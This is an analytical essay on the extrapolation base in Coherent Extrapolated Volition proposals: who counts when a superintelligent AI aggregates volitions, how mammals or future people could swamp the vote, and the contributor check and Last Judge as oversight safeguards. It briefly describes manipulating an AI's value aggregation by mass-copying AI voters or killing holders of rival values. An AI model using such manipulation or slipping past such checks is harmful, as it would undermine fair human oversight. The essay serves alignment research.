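# How a broad extrapolation base can be swamped or manipulated

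## What an extrapolation base is, and why including too many beings can look cheap

Extrapolated volition is what a being would want if it knew more, thought longer and were more as it wishes to be. The idea comes from a debate over what goal designers should give an AI far more capable than any human. Some proposals would have such an AI work out the extrapolated volitions of a set of beings, called the extrapolation base, then combine them and act on the result. The base might include only people alive today, or it might also include animals, people not yet born, beings that could exist but may never do so, and digital minds, which their makers could copy, speed up or design because they run on computer hardware. A larger base leaves fewer beings without a say, but it raises the risk of swamping, in which one class of beings decides the result because it outnumbers all the others.

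Extrapolating a person's wishes means taking a model of their mind, changing it, for example by adding a fact, and working out what the changed mind would want. Arbital's online reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks you to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. You find no orange juice, but there is lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you suppose your friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. The change can also be something other than a new fact. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodwill, might reconsider on seeing how much bitterness lay behind the campaign.

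### From one friend to humankind

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) extended the idea from one person to all of humankind. The proposal, usually shortened to CEV, is that an AI should act on what people's extrapolated volitions agree on, and hold back where they would still disagree after learning more and reflecting. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want protection from a machine that turns people into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and not interfere with the toppings.

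Yudkowsky named three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. Spread is unpredictability about which of several things the person would end up wanting. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with the wish if the distance were short, but would find their own volition incomprehensible if it were long.

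Yudkowsky called CEV an initial dynamic, meaning the first procedure the designers set running, which may then rewrite or replace itself. Its purpose is to find out what procedure humankind would want, which could be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or no AI of this kind at all. The base can change too. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of people alive today and let their majority volition choose, on the next round, whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. A mistake about the base therefore looks survivable, because it could be corrected later.

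### Three choices that the designers have to make

Later correction still needs a starting point. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that any scheme which draws an AI's ethics from the views of a group requires three choices: standing (who belongs to the group), measurement (how to find out what each member values), and aggregation (how to combine the findings into one view that the AI can act on). Designers cannot leave these choices to the AI by telling it to consult the group, because the choices define the group and the method for consulting it. Democracies face the same problem when they vote on who may vote. In the United States and other countries, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

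People quickly disagree about who should have standing. A commenter on the Arbital article imagined five claimants. One wants equal weight for every living person, and another wants it for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. A rich claimant wants weight in proportion to present influence, an old-fashioned one wants to count all humans who have ever lived, and a parent of many children wants to count future generations. Baum's survey of candidates also includes ecosystems, extraterrestrials, AIs and "posthumans", the technologically enhanced successors of present people.

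The method used to measure people's values can reverse the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future against the present. The annual discount rates ran from minus 6 percent, at which future gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which they count for nothing, and much of the variation appears to come from the method of measuring. Extrapolation is itself a method of measuring, and Baum doubts that it always improves on the views people started with. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reflection led him to conclude that humans should stop having children. Animals and future people cannot report their values, so designers who give them standing may need to choose a proxy to speak for them. That choice then determines a very large number of votes.

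For aggregation there are several main rules:

- Equal votes count every being in the base once, and the larger number wins.
- A sum of preference strengths adds up how much each being cares, so a few intense preferences can outweigh many mild ones.
- Weighted votes give some beings more say than others, for instance in proportion to their cognitive sophistication.
- Bargaining lets each party concede on what matters little to it in return for influence over what matters most, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model".
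- Yudkowsky's 2004 rule looks for coherence, which depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as on the number of people who hold them.

None of these rules is neutral. Equal votes can produce a cycle: if one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Counting the strength of preferences can break the cycle, but only if there is a common scale for comparing how much different beings care, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. Weighting by sophistication protects humans from being outvoted by bacteria, but it also gives humans less weight than any more sophisticated minds in the base. Designers may also pick a rule without noticing. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on aligning AI with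 human values tends to rely on combining people's views, often implicitly.

Yudkowsky's rule for combining preferences would shape any later correction of the base. Under it, a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. The rule is meant to require less consensus to prevent something than to bring about a specific future. Yudkowsky had second thoughts within two days. He saw that such rules could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, since people who must compromise on everything must also compromise on how to stop compromising. He decided that the rules belonged mainly to a later stage, and that the initial dynamic might have to let a sufficiently strong win rewrite it entirely. CEV therefore has no settled aggregation rule for the stage at which the base matters most.

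### The asymmetry argument

When designers are unsure whether some kind of being belongs in the base, there is a natural argument for including it. If including it turns out to be a mistake, a later decision can down-weight it, meaning reduce or remove its influence, whereas a being wrongly left out can get in only if those already in the base take up its cause.

The history of women's suffrage partly supports the first half of this argument. Women could not vote on their own enfranchisement, so they depended on the goodwill of the men who could. But men did eventually give them the vote, and the people in Yudkowsky's base could likewise admit chimpanzees.

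The second half is the down-weighting assumption: wrongly included beings cost little because they will lose their undue influence later. A little algebra shows how much work it does. Let *p* be the probability that a being belongs in the base, *E* the cost of excluding it if it does, and *I* the cost of including it if it does not. Inclusion has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *I* / (*I* + *E*).

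If the two mistakes are equally bad, a being should be included only if it is more likely than not to belong. If wrong inclusion is nine times as bad as wrong exclusion, *p* must exceed 0.9. A slight chance is enough only when *I* is close to zero. Precautionary inclusion, the policy of admitting beings on a slight chance that they belong, therefore needs a reason to think that *I* is very small. One possible reason is that beings included by mistake can be down-weighted later. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, would admit any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, but relies on the volitions of potential victims to block terrible outcomes rather than on later down-weighting.

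The formula also treats *I* as a fixed harm per being, when the harm depends on how many beings are wrongly included. Wrongly including one being among billions of equal voters does almost no harm, even if nobody ever corrects the mistake. Including a whole class of them may also do little harm until the class is large enough to outvote everyone else, and then the loss may be total. Decisions about standing are nearly always about classes, so intuitions about a single doubtful case are a poor guide to them.

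In CEV, the extrapolated base itself decides whom to admit and whom to down-weight, so it would have to correct both wrongful exclusions and wrongful inclusions. A base that wrongly excludes some beings lacks their votes when it reconsiders the decision, but wrongly included members can vote and have a motive to oppose their own removal. Wrongful inclusion may therefore even be the harder mistake to correct. When Yudkowsky rejects a base of all mammals, he treats inclusion as the mistake that designers risk making permanent.

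Yudkowsky left open whether different initial dynamics would all converge on essentially the same final arrangement or each settle into its own, stable by its own standards. If they converge, starting with the wrong base would make little difference to the final arrangement. If they don't, the beings in the first base help choose the standard by which everyone later judges whether they belonged there, so a swamped base could produce a standard by which its own composition seems fine. Nobody has run such a process, so convergence is a hope, and needing it should count against a design.

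### When down-weighting would work

Wrongly including beings and down-weighting them later does little harm only if four conditions hold. Those who decide the correction must not themselves be swamped. The correction must come before anything irreversible happens. There must be a way to tell wrongly included beings from the rest. And it must be impossible for anyone to enlarge the base to suit themselves.

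Whether wrongly included beings can swamp the vote on a correction depends partly on their share of it. Assume equal votes, a simple majority, and that every such being votes to keep its influence. If they hold 10 percent of the votes, about 56 percent of the other members must support the correction. At 30 percent the figure is about 71 percent, and at 50 percent even unanimous support from the others is not enough. Yudkowsky accepted that the initial dynamic could not re-weight volitions, for example by wisdom or kindness, without a majority vote of the extrapolated volitions. Under his coherence rule, a smaller group might block the change if it cared intensely and clearly about keeping its place. Letting a strong win rewrite everything removes that obstacle, but it gives the same power to a swamping majority, and Yudkowsky conceded that 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise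 the other 20 percent.

Designers could instead let people outside the swamped group correct the result. Arbital describes a plan of this kind, in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors approves or rejects the result for everyone. Extra voters in the main base could not outvote the contributors in that decision. But the plan privileges one group, which a base of all humankind was supposed to avoid.

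If the AI settles who counts before it acts on the world, wrongly including some beings may do no harm. If it acts first, those beings may already have used resources, created more of their own kind or changed the rules for the next vote. Yudkowsky wanted the initial dynamic to begin without having taken any irreversible step, and he warned that certain rules are harder to remove from the structure than to add. He also considered a safeguard called the Last Judge, a person who sees the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. A Last Judge who recognised a swamped result could stop it but could not repair the base. Yudkowsky expected that at some point after such checks the AI would run irrevocably, with no special role left for its programmers.

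Someone has to supply a criterion for deciding which beings were wrongly included. Baum notes that excluding violent and antisocial people requires first defining them, and definitions of madness have changed greatly over the centuries. Yudkowsky objected that programmers who write their own standard of wisdom into the AI are taking over the world by proxy. Under the fallback plan on Arbital, if the contributors reject the first result, the AI discards every extrapolated decision process that, given unchecked power, would neither consult others nor care about their welfare. This tests for ruthlessness rather than wrongful inclusion, so it would remove a selfish human with every right to a say and keep a benign program with no claim to one. A group's size alone can't be the criterion either. Baum compares disenfranchising AIs merely because they would outvote humans to the white minority disenfranchising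 the black majority in apartheid South Africa.

The last condition is that nobody has both a motive and the means to turn a wrongly included tenth of the base into a majority. Otherwise, the error may not stay manageable. One danger that Baum (2024) describes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* is that people could kill those who hold rival values, so that an AI that consults everyone alive finds only the killers' values. Baum imagines one country building an AI that gives standing to all current humans, and a second country, which has spent its money on weapons, wiping out the first. Adding voters may be easier than removing them. If AIs have standing, someone could mass-produce them by copying software onto new hardware, and anyone who later found a way to alter one copy's values might be able to alter them all.

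## Including all mammals: Yudkowsky's case for starting with living humans

Mammals are a simpler test of the down-weighting assumption than software, because nobody can multiply them quickly. They also have a serious claim to a say, since pigs and mice can plausibly suffer and an AI that acted on CEV would shape all their lives. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives three replies to people who ask why the extrapolation base should not include all mammals.

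Yudkowsky's first reply is that including all mammals may make an error permanent. People who think mammals matter enough to deserve a vote could be wrong. If they are right, and almost everyone would agree after enough thought, then extrapolated humans will reach that conclusion and act on it even if mammals are left out of the base. If they are wrong, extrapolated humans can discover that too, but if mammals are already in the base, the discovery might come too late to matter.

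The second is that extrapolated animals may want terrible things. Caring about an animal's welfare is different from giving its wishes power over the world, and nobody knows what a badger would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Including animals in order to spare them pain could end up causing animals pain. Yudkowsky imagines them outvoting the humans and choosing a world in which they become "God-Emperors" and rule over other animals, who suffer.

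The third concerns fairness between people. Not everyone cares about animals, and some people might not even after extrapolation. Under a bargaining rule such as Bostrom's parliamentary model, people who care about animals can use their influence to protect them. If designers gave the animals votes instead, those people would get that protection without having to use their influence, and everyone who wanted something else would lose out. Yudkowsky sees no reason for programmers to favour people who care about animals in this way.

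Yudkowsky expects animals to be easy to protect. He doubts that most people would gain much from hurting them in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to stop it. That is plausible for farming, where people want the meat and not the suffering, but less plausible for wild animals. In *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, Tomasik points to people who want to spread life through the universe regardless of suffering, and to others who want to keep nature free from human interference. Anyone who wanted to use their influence to relieve the suffering of wild animals would be competing with both groups.

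The reply about fixing errors in place also depends on a theory of ethics. Yudkowsky equates what is right, for a given person, with what that person's extrapolated volition would want, so humans who reject the animals' claims after full reflection have made no mistake. Someone who thinks animals have a claim regardless of what humans conclude will answer that humans could reflect perfectly by their own standards and still wrong the animals. Tomasik goes further and calls any choice of minds arbitrary, because whoever chooses is already putting their own values into the process. Yudkowsky could grant much of this, since his case requires only that living humans are a better starting group than all mammals and that starting with them allows the group to change later.

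### Why exclusion is the easier mistake to correct

Yudkowsky made his 2004 remark that a later vote could admit chimpanzees while arguing against an AI that simply grants each individual's wishes. Such an AI needs rules about what counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other, and no vote could change those rules because the design has no way to make collective decisions. A collective procedure can turn itself into an individual one but not the other way round, so he called that step a "one-way hatch". He used the status of chimpanzees as an example of a question that designers should leave open. He took the question seriously, and in the same paper he listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the normal practices that people might one day see as they now see slavery.

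Yudkowsky reverses the down-weighting assumption by arguing that designers can exclude beings whose inclusion is in doubt now and admit them later. A majority of the extrapolated humans could vote to admit wrongly excluded chimpanzees, however many chimpanzees there are, whereas wrongly included chimpanzees would have a vote on whether to remove them.

Even if nothing blocks a correction, it may not happen. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) attributes much past progress against discrimination and cruelty to the victims, who persuaded, protested and went on strike. Chickens can do none of this, and humans slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Extrapolation should make up for some of the missing pressure, since it exposes each person to arguments that animals cannot make. But if humans would still be indifferent after hearing every argument, the excluded animals have no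 other way into the base. Starting with humans therefore leaves these animals less protected than the humans in the base.

### The vote on down-weighting

Suppose that the base contains *H* rightly included beings and *N* wrongly included ones, each with one vote, and that someone proposes to down-weight the wrongly included. To give the proposal its best chance, suppose that all *H* vote for it. Let *q* be the share of the *N* who also vote for it, and *t* the share of all votes that it needs. It passes when

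(*H* + *qN*) / (*H* + *N*) ≥ *t*,

which rearranges to

*q* ≥ *t* − (1 − *t*)*H*/*N*.

Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 80 billion other mammals, a round number chosen for illustration, and that none of those other mammals should have had a vote. Under a simple majority, *t* is 1/2, so *q* must be at least 0.5 − 0.05, or 45 percent. This means that even if every human votes in favour, 36 billion of the other mammals must vote to reduce their own influence. If the proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, *q* must be at least about 63 percent.

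| Wrongly included beings, against 8 billion humans | Share of them that must agree, simple majority | Share of them that must agree, two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0% (a tie, counted as passing) | 33.3% |
| 16 billion | 25% | 50% |
| 80 billion | 45% | 63.3% |
| 800 billion | 49.5% | 66.3% |

Human influence shrinks as *N* grows, because humans enter the formula only through the ratio *H*/*N*. As that ratio approaches zero, *q* approaches *t*, and the wrongly included beings in effect decide the outcome among themselves. With 80 billion nonhuman mammals in the base and a simple majority rule, a proposal needs 45 percent of their votes if every human votes for it and 55 percent if every human votes against it, a difference of ten percentage points. With 800 billion nonhuman mammals, the difference falls to one point.

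Yudkowsky designed his 2004 rules to make blocking a change easier than agreeing on one, and any such rule raises *t*. Suppose that anything more than a tenth of the votes can block a change, so that *t* is 0.9. Then a little over 11 percent of the 80 billion mammals could veto their own demotion. Even if there were only about 900 million mammals, they could stop a change that all 8 billion humans wanted if they all voted together.

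The 2004 rules discount wishes that would be hard to explain to the being who supposedly holds them, as any extrapolated wish of a mouse would be, but they discount wishes for something more heavily than wishes against something. In Yudkowsky's example, people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Under this rule, extrapolated mammals would have little power to make themselves God-Emperors, but they would have a good deal of power to stop anyone from taking away their votes.

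Conflict among the animals would not help much either. Yudkowsky observed that hatreds between groups tend to cancel out, while goodwill towards everyone adds up. Each species' wish to rule the others would likewise cancel out unless one species had a majority, but the wish to keep a vote would not, because every species can hold it at once. Humans might propose to down-weight one species at a time with the support of the rest, but well-informed minds would see that their own species would eventually be down-weighted too.

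Designers could avoid the problem by giving each mammal only a fraction of a vote from the start. If each has *w* votes, *wN* replaces *N* in the formula. With 80 billion mammals, humans could then pass a change alone under a simple majority if *w* were at most 0.1, and under a nine-tenths rule if it were at most about 0.011. This would work, but the designers would be making the decision that the down-weighting assumption let them postpone, and they would have to know *N* to make it. The designers could instead make inclusion provisional, so that the mammals lose their votes unless a later ballot renews them. Humans would hold about 9 percent of the votes in that ballot, so they could block renewal only if it needed more than about 91 percent support.

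### Would extrapolated animals vote for their own demotion?

Defenders of wide inclusion can answer that 45 or 63 percent is no great obstacle, because the voters would know more and have thought longer than any living mouse, and would accept a sound argument that they deserve less weight. Similarly, a commenter on Tomasik's essay thought the best outcome would be to include people's abhorrent values at first and then see them "extrapolated into oblivion" or cancelled by others. The wish to torture sinful children, for instance, might disappear with slightly more intelligence and wisdom. Another commenter asked how anyone could guarantee that this would happen.

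Humans sometimes give up influence for the sake of a principle. A juror who discovers a family tie to the defendant may ask to leave the jury because they care about a fair verdict and agree with the court about what fairness requires. An extrapolated animal might likewise vote for its own demotion if it cared more about a fair distribution of votes than about its own vote, and if its idea of a fair distribution were close enough to the human one.

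Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into three components: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. The mammalian values include attachment, loss, playfulness and anxiety, but also anger and territoriality. If this is right, an extrapolated pig would be much less alien than a mind designed from scratch, and it might well understand why humans protect their young. But arguments about who deserves a vote draw heavily on human cognition and culture, which the pig lacks, and territoriality would hardly make it more willing to give up power.

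Extrapolation might not supply what is missing. Yudkowsky insisted that it must start from a being's present self and follow that being's own judgement of what counts as wiser. He saw that this creates a problem for human infants, because nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at becoming a human adult. That direction comes only from its genes and its parents. If the AI extrapolated the infant's wishes in isolation, the result might be a super-infant that never wanted to grow up. A procedure that may not lead a human baby to human morality is unlikely to lead a vole there.

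Even a being that understands a moral argument may not act on it. Forethought distinguishes two people who might both seem to want what is best. One helps the poor and believes that this is best, but would carry on even if she learned that something else was better. The other wants to do whatever is best, and would change course if she learned what that was. A good argument would lead an animal to give up its vote only if the animal resembled the second person. If it simply loved its young and its group, then with greater intelligence it would mainly see how much they stood to lose.

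Other beings might sincerely want to do what is best but still disagree about what that is. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. People who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. Other mammals do not start from the same spot as humans. An extrapolated wolf might conclude in good faith that wolves deserve more weight.

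Self-demotion is easiest to imagine where the original mistake was purely factual. Suppose designers admit a species because they think it can suffer, and the AI then discovers that the species can't. Every voter who believes only sentient beings should have a vote will agree to remove it. But the members of the species might not believe this, even after extrapolation, and they may have most of the votes.

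Designers could improve the odds by extrapolating the animals together with humans. CEV already extrapolates what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", and an animal that had grown up with humans might learn to weigh their arguments. But its vote would add less to what humans already want as its reasoning became more human. An extrapolated pig might still contribute some knowledge of what a pig's life is like, but an AI could give humans that knowledge without giving pigs a vote.

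Members of a species have similar minds, so the same extrapolation would probably lead nearly all of them to the same vote. The good and bad cases therefore wouldn't average out neatly. The value of *q* would depend on the few most numerous species, probably rodents and bats, whatever the apes and elephants concluded. The hope that extrapolated beings would accept their own demotion has to hold for those species in particular.

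### The contributor check

The contributor check, a yes-or-no vote on the result by the project's contributors, could correct a swamped base from outside, although Yudkowsky designed it with a different danger in mind. He supposed that 90 percent of humanity, however well extrapolated, might endorse a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. They might enjoy their power so much that even a bargaining rule would not save the minority's objection. Arbital gives the procedure in these steps:

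1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. It deletes any worry about the coming check from the extrapolated people, so that the threat of a veto cannot shape the result.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and lets them vote yes or no. They cannot amend anything. The AI also deletes any strategic thought that a later option might suit them better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.
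3. If they vote yes, the AI acts on the result for everyone.
4. If they vote no, the AI starts again with all living humans but discards the ruthless decision processes.
5. The contributors vote yes or no on this fallback. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people reconsider what to do, or follow a plan they agreed on beforehand.

The contributors' vote does not depend on *N*, so swamping the base does not affect the check, however large the base is. The fallback would also happen to fix a base swamped by mammals, since it starts again from living humans. But the contributors can only reject results they find intolerable, so a result that gave humans a comfortable part of the world and left the rest to rodents might pass.

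The check gives one small group a power that nobody else has, and most of that power goes to the group's largest contributors. Yudkowsky had written in 2004 that programmers do not inherently deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and he kept this one crude. The procedure can end only with the result for everyone, with the fallback, or with a shutdown, so the contributors' votes carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. He had proposed the same limit in 2004, when he thought that programmers might fairly have three tries at a satisfactory outcome but warned against looking through sixteen for one they liked. The limit restricts how finely the contributors can steer the outcome, but a great deal still depends on their choice, because two votes of no would end the project for everyone.

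A veto also lets the prejudices of one time and place block an improvement. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at the outcome before approving it, and recoil because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. Extrapolating the contributors instead of asking them directly should reduce this danger, but any bias that survives their reflection would remain. Yudkowsky defends the veto on the principle that "our own power may not be used against us", arguing that fairness does not oblige the builders to run an AI they would regret ever having built. He defends the fallback similarly, arguing that people who would disregard everyone else if they had the power are badly placed to complain when others disregard them.

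### How far the case for a small base goes

Yudkowsky admits that two of his replies about mammals would equally justify extrapolating only the contributors. The contributors could be wrong to think that the rest of humanity should have a say, and if they are right, their own extrapolated volitions can arrange it. They can also care about other people without including them, and those people's extrapolated volitions might contain something horrific. Voting also favors starting small, because members of a small base can add others without asking them, while members of a large base must persuade the beings they want to remove. A designer who cared only about keeping mistakes correctable would therefore start with a single person.

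Only the reply about fairness counts against that conclusion. Yudkowsky wants a boundary that people who disagree about almost everything can agree on in advance, and "everyone now alive" stands out as a simple one. It leaves out the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, who cannot complain and whom the living can vote to include. (Yudkowsky gives much the same answer about sapient beings elsewhere in the multiverse.) It includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, although they cannot complain either. He includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, they will live in the resulting future, their relatives might take offence, and the boundary stays simple. But many mammals will live in that future too, and some have owners who would take offence. Moret argues that powerless animals have the same claim as powerless humans. That leaves simplicity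 as the main reason to exclude animals.

A reader of the Arbital article objected to the boundary from the opposite direction, questioning whether every living human should get an equal vote. If the aim is to stop people from fighting over the AI, each person needs enough influence to have no reason to fight. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who are the people best able to make trouble. The need for cooperation therefore does not by itself justify one vote per living human.

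Yudkowsky also raises another plan that the contributor check makes possible. Designers could extrapolate all mammals first, let the contributors vote on the result, and go back to humans alone if the answer is no. Wrongly including mammals would then seem easy to undo after all, because the mammals could not outvote the people who decide whether to drop them. Yudkowsky answers on political grounds that nobody has to offer mammals a vote to secure agreement, because they do not sponsor the project, cannot choose to let it go ahead, and will not be angry with people who seem to be taking over the world. He does not argue that the plan would be unsafe, but there is a reason to think it would be. The contributors vote before the AI acts, and they reject only what they find intolerable. If they let a merely disappointing result through, the mammals would stay in the base, and in the example of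 80 billion mammals, the 8 billion humans would hold 9 percent of the votes in any later attempt to remove them.

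## Including future people: a majority that does not exist yet

Future people have a stronger claim to a say than mice or badgers. They will have human or nearly human minds, and they will live in whatever world the AI brings about. They may also outnumber living people by far more than the ten to one in the mammal example.

### How many people may yet live

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimated the number of future people in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which argues that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They count any descendants with at least the moral status of humans, including digital ones. For their most cautious figure, 10¹⁴, they assume that humankind never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, with ten billion lives per century. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same figure from a 0.1 percent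 chance that humankind lasts a billion years, until Earth becomes uninhabitable. Greaves and MacAskill's main figure is 10²⁴, which they consider the lowest reasonable estimate.

| Estimate | Expected future people | Share of an equal vote left to 8 billion living people |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 1 vote in 12,500 (0.008%) |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 1 vote in 125 million |
| Main | 10²⁴ | 1 vote in 125 trillion |

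Pessimism about human survival barely changes these shares. An even chance that no more people will ever live only halves the expected number. A small chance of a very populous future can change the shares far more, because each expected number is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability, and one such future can supply nearly all of it. On Greaves and MacAskill's numbers, a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected people.

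That is a strange way to hand out votes, though it may be a sensible way to estimate how much good an action could do, since a small chance of an enormous benefit is worth something. The inhabitants of a galaxy that humankind will almost certainly never settle would outvote the 10¹⁴ people who will probably live on Earth by 10¹⁸ to one.

### Why the unborn might deserve a vote

Democratic theorists often appeal to the all-affected principle, that a decision should take account of everyone it significantly affects. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non-Existence*, describes two ways in which democracies fail future people. Misrepresentation means getting their interests wrong, through ignorance or bias. Negligence means failing to give those interests proper weight, which is especially likely when the living would have to pay, as they do for pensions or climate policy.

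Extrapolation should reduce misrepresentation of future people more than negligence toward them. If living people knew everything the AI knew, they would have a good idea of what their descendants will need, but they might still not care, just as they might not care about animals.

Yudkowsky cared about the "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" that might follow, but he still started with the living because they carry the "seed complexity", the human values from which later ones will grow. He thought at least some key decisions rightly belong to the living, though later generations could rethink those decisions. Yet he guessed that the extrapolated will of the living might impose a bill of rights on every later system, forever, even if people changed their minds. Nearly everyone who ever lives would then be subject to rules they had no vote on.

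CEV offers future people some protection, because the AI is meant to look ahead for regret and change course before it happens. But it looks only for regret among the people in the base. Someone born in the year 3000 might regret things that no one alive today would regret after any amount of reflection.

### A base that depends on its own output

If designers include future people, the AI needs to know who those people will be, and that depends on what the AI does.

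The philosopher Derek Parfit's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984) made famous the argument that who exists depends on when conception takes place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that even a split-second delay would probably mean a different sperm cell and so a different child. Large policies change whom people marry and when they have children, and the differences spread. In a passage quoted in Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Parfit finds it plausible that after three centuries, nobody living in a community would also have existed if it had chosen a different policy.

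This results in a moral puzzle called the non-identity problem. If a generation uses up its resources, people several centuries later will live worse. But those particular people would never have existed if the generation had conserved, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say whom the depletion has harmed. Parfit thought the lower quality of life must still count against depletion. Many philosophers agree, and conclude that a choice can be wrong without being worse for anyone.

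Some choices do not affect who will exist in the future. In Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. The same people would have existed if he had checked it. For a choice that small, an AI could list the people affected and then work out what they would want. But an AI acting for all humankind would change work, travel, health and marriage everywhere, and therefore who comes to exist. It would also influence how those people grow up, and so what they want.

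In symbols, let *B* be the base and *O* the outcome. The outcome depends on the base, *O* = *F*(*B*), and the base depends on the outcome, *B* = *G*(*O*). The AI therefore needs an outcome that satisfies

*O* = *F*(*G*(*O*)),

which is an outcome that its own inhabitants would choose. There may be no such outcome. If people raised in comfort would choose a harder world, and people raised in hardship would choose a comfortable one, the calculation goes back and forth forever.

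There may also be more than one possible future majority. Tännsjö imagines a choice between policy A, which leads to ten billion very happy people, and policy B, which leads to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Under either policy, the people it creates are glad it was chosen, because they would not otherwise have existed. If future people vote on that basis, they will approve whichever policy is chosen. Tännsjö rejects the conclusion that the living may do as they please. Extrapolated people might vote less selfishly, since someone can be glad to exist and still think that a world without them would have been better.

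Yudkowsky raised a related worry in 2004, even with a base of living people. CEV predicts what people will come to value, but its output is one of the main forces shaping that future, and he was still looking for an order of calculation that would avoid "an infinite recursion". In a separate discussion of who should define wisdom, the same paper suggested that a calculation could repeat until it reached a steady state. An AI could try this with future people by forecasting a population, extrapolating its values, recalculating the outcome and repeating. In Tännsjö's example, though, both policies are steady states, so the result would depend on the first forecast, and whoever chose that forecast would decide which future people were counted.

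Who will exist depends on what the AI does, so designers could avoid circularity by including the people who would exist if it did nothing. Arbital cautions against relying on that future because people trying to modify their own brains might, within a thousand years, have accidentally reduced themselves to mindless bliss. This base would also give votes to people whom the AI's actions would then prevent from existing.

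Another possible solution comes from the debate over whether future people have rights. In *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy describes a proposal to give rights to future people as a type, whoever they turn out to be. This works for a right to clean air, which anyone born in 2300 will need, but not for a vote in CEV, because extrapolation starts from a particular mind and a type of person doesn't have one.

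### Three rules in one valley

Even if an AI could forecast future people and their wishes, its designers would still have to decide how much weight to give them. They could count every expected person equally, give all future people together a fixed share of the vote, or give them no votes and rely on living people to care about them.

Suppose a valley has ten inhabitants, six who want to keep it wild and four who want to build towns. The first group expects two descendants per person, 12 in all, and the second expects four per person, 16 in all. Assume that descendants share their ancestors' view. Under the fixed share, each living person has one vote, and future people have five votes in total, divided between the two sides in proportion to their numbers.

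The valley also has a lake. Seven of the ten would still want to drain it after full reflection, while the other three and all 28 descendants would want to keep it.

| Rule | Wild against towns | The same, if the towns side expects 40 descendants | Keep the lake against drain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected headcount | 18 to 20 | 18 to 44 | 31 to 7 |
| Fixed share | 8.1 to 6.9 | 7.2 to 7.8 | 8 to 7 |
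| Concern of the living | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 | 3 to 7 |

Under expected headcount, the towns side wins with a minority of the living, and each side gains by planning larger families. If the towns side raises its planned descendants to 40 and the wild side answers with 60, the wild side wins by 66 to 44, and the living's share of the votes falls from 26 percent to 9 percent. The descendants need not exist before the vote, so a believable promise is enough. The promise can even be sincere, since a group that would have room for a million descendants only if it won could honestly promise to have them if it did.

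A fixed share limits the swamping but leaves some of the incentive. The towns side can still win by taking most of the future people's five votes, which it does once it expects more than 28 descendants. A smaller share would prevent this. If a fraction *m* of the living agree on something and future people hold a fraction *s* of all votes, no number of descendants can outvote that majority as long as

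*s* < 1 − 1/(2*m*).

For a majority of 60 percent, *s* must be below one-sixth. In the valley it was one-third.

Relying on living people's concern for future people prevents the swamping and removes the direct reward for promising to have descendants. Such a promise could still persuade voters who think more happy lives make a better world, but others would be free to disagree. But under a simple majority, the 28 descendants lose the lake because too few living people care about it. Under a bargaining rule, the three who want to keep it might save it by giving way on something else.

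### Reserved seats and their critics

Political philosophers have debated an idea close to a fixed share for decades. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed in 1983 that legislatures reserve seats for representatives of posterity, and Andrew Dobson later suggested who might elect them. Ekeli (2016) explains in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* that Dobson would have environmentalists stand in for future voters and elect representatives from among themselves. Dobson gave no number of seats, so Ekeli assumes 5 or 10 percent. If future people held 10 percent of the votes in an extrapolation base, they could not outvote a majority of more than about 56 percent of the living.

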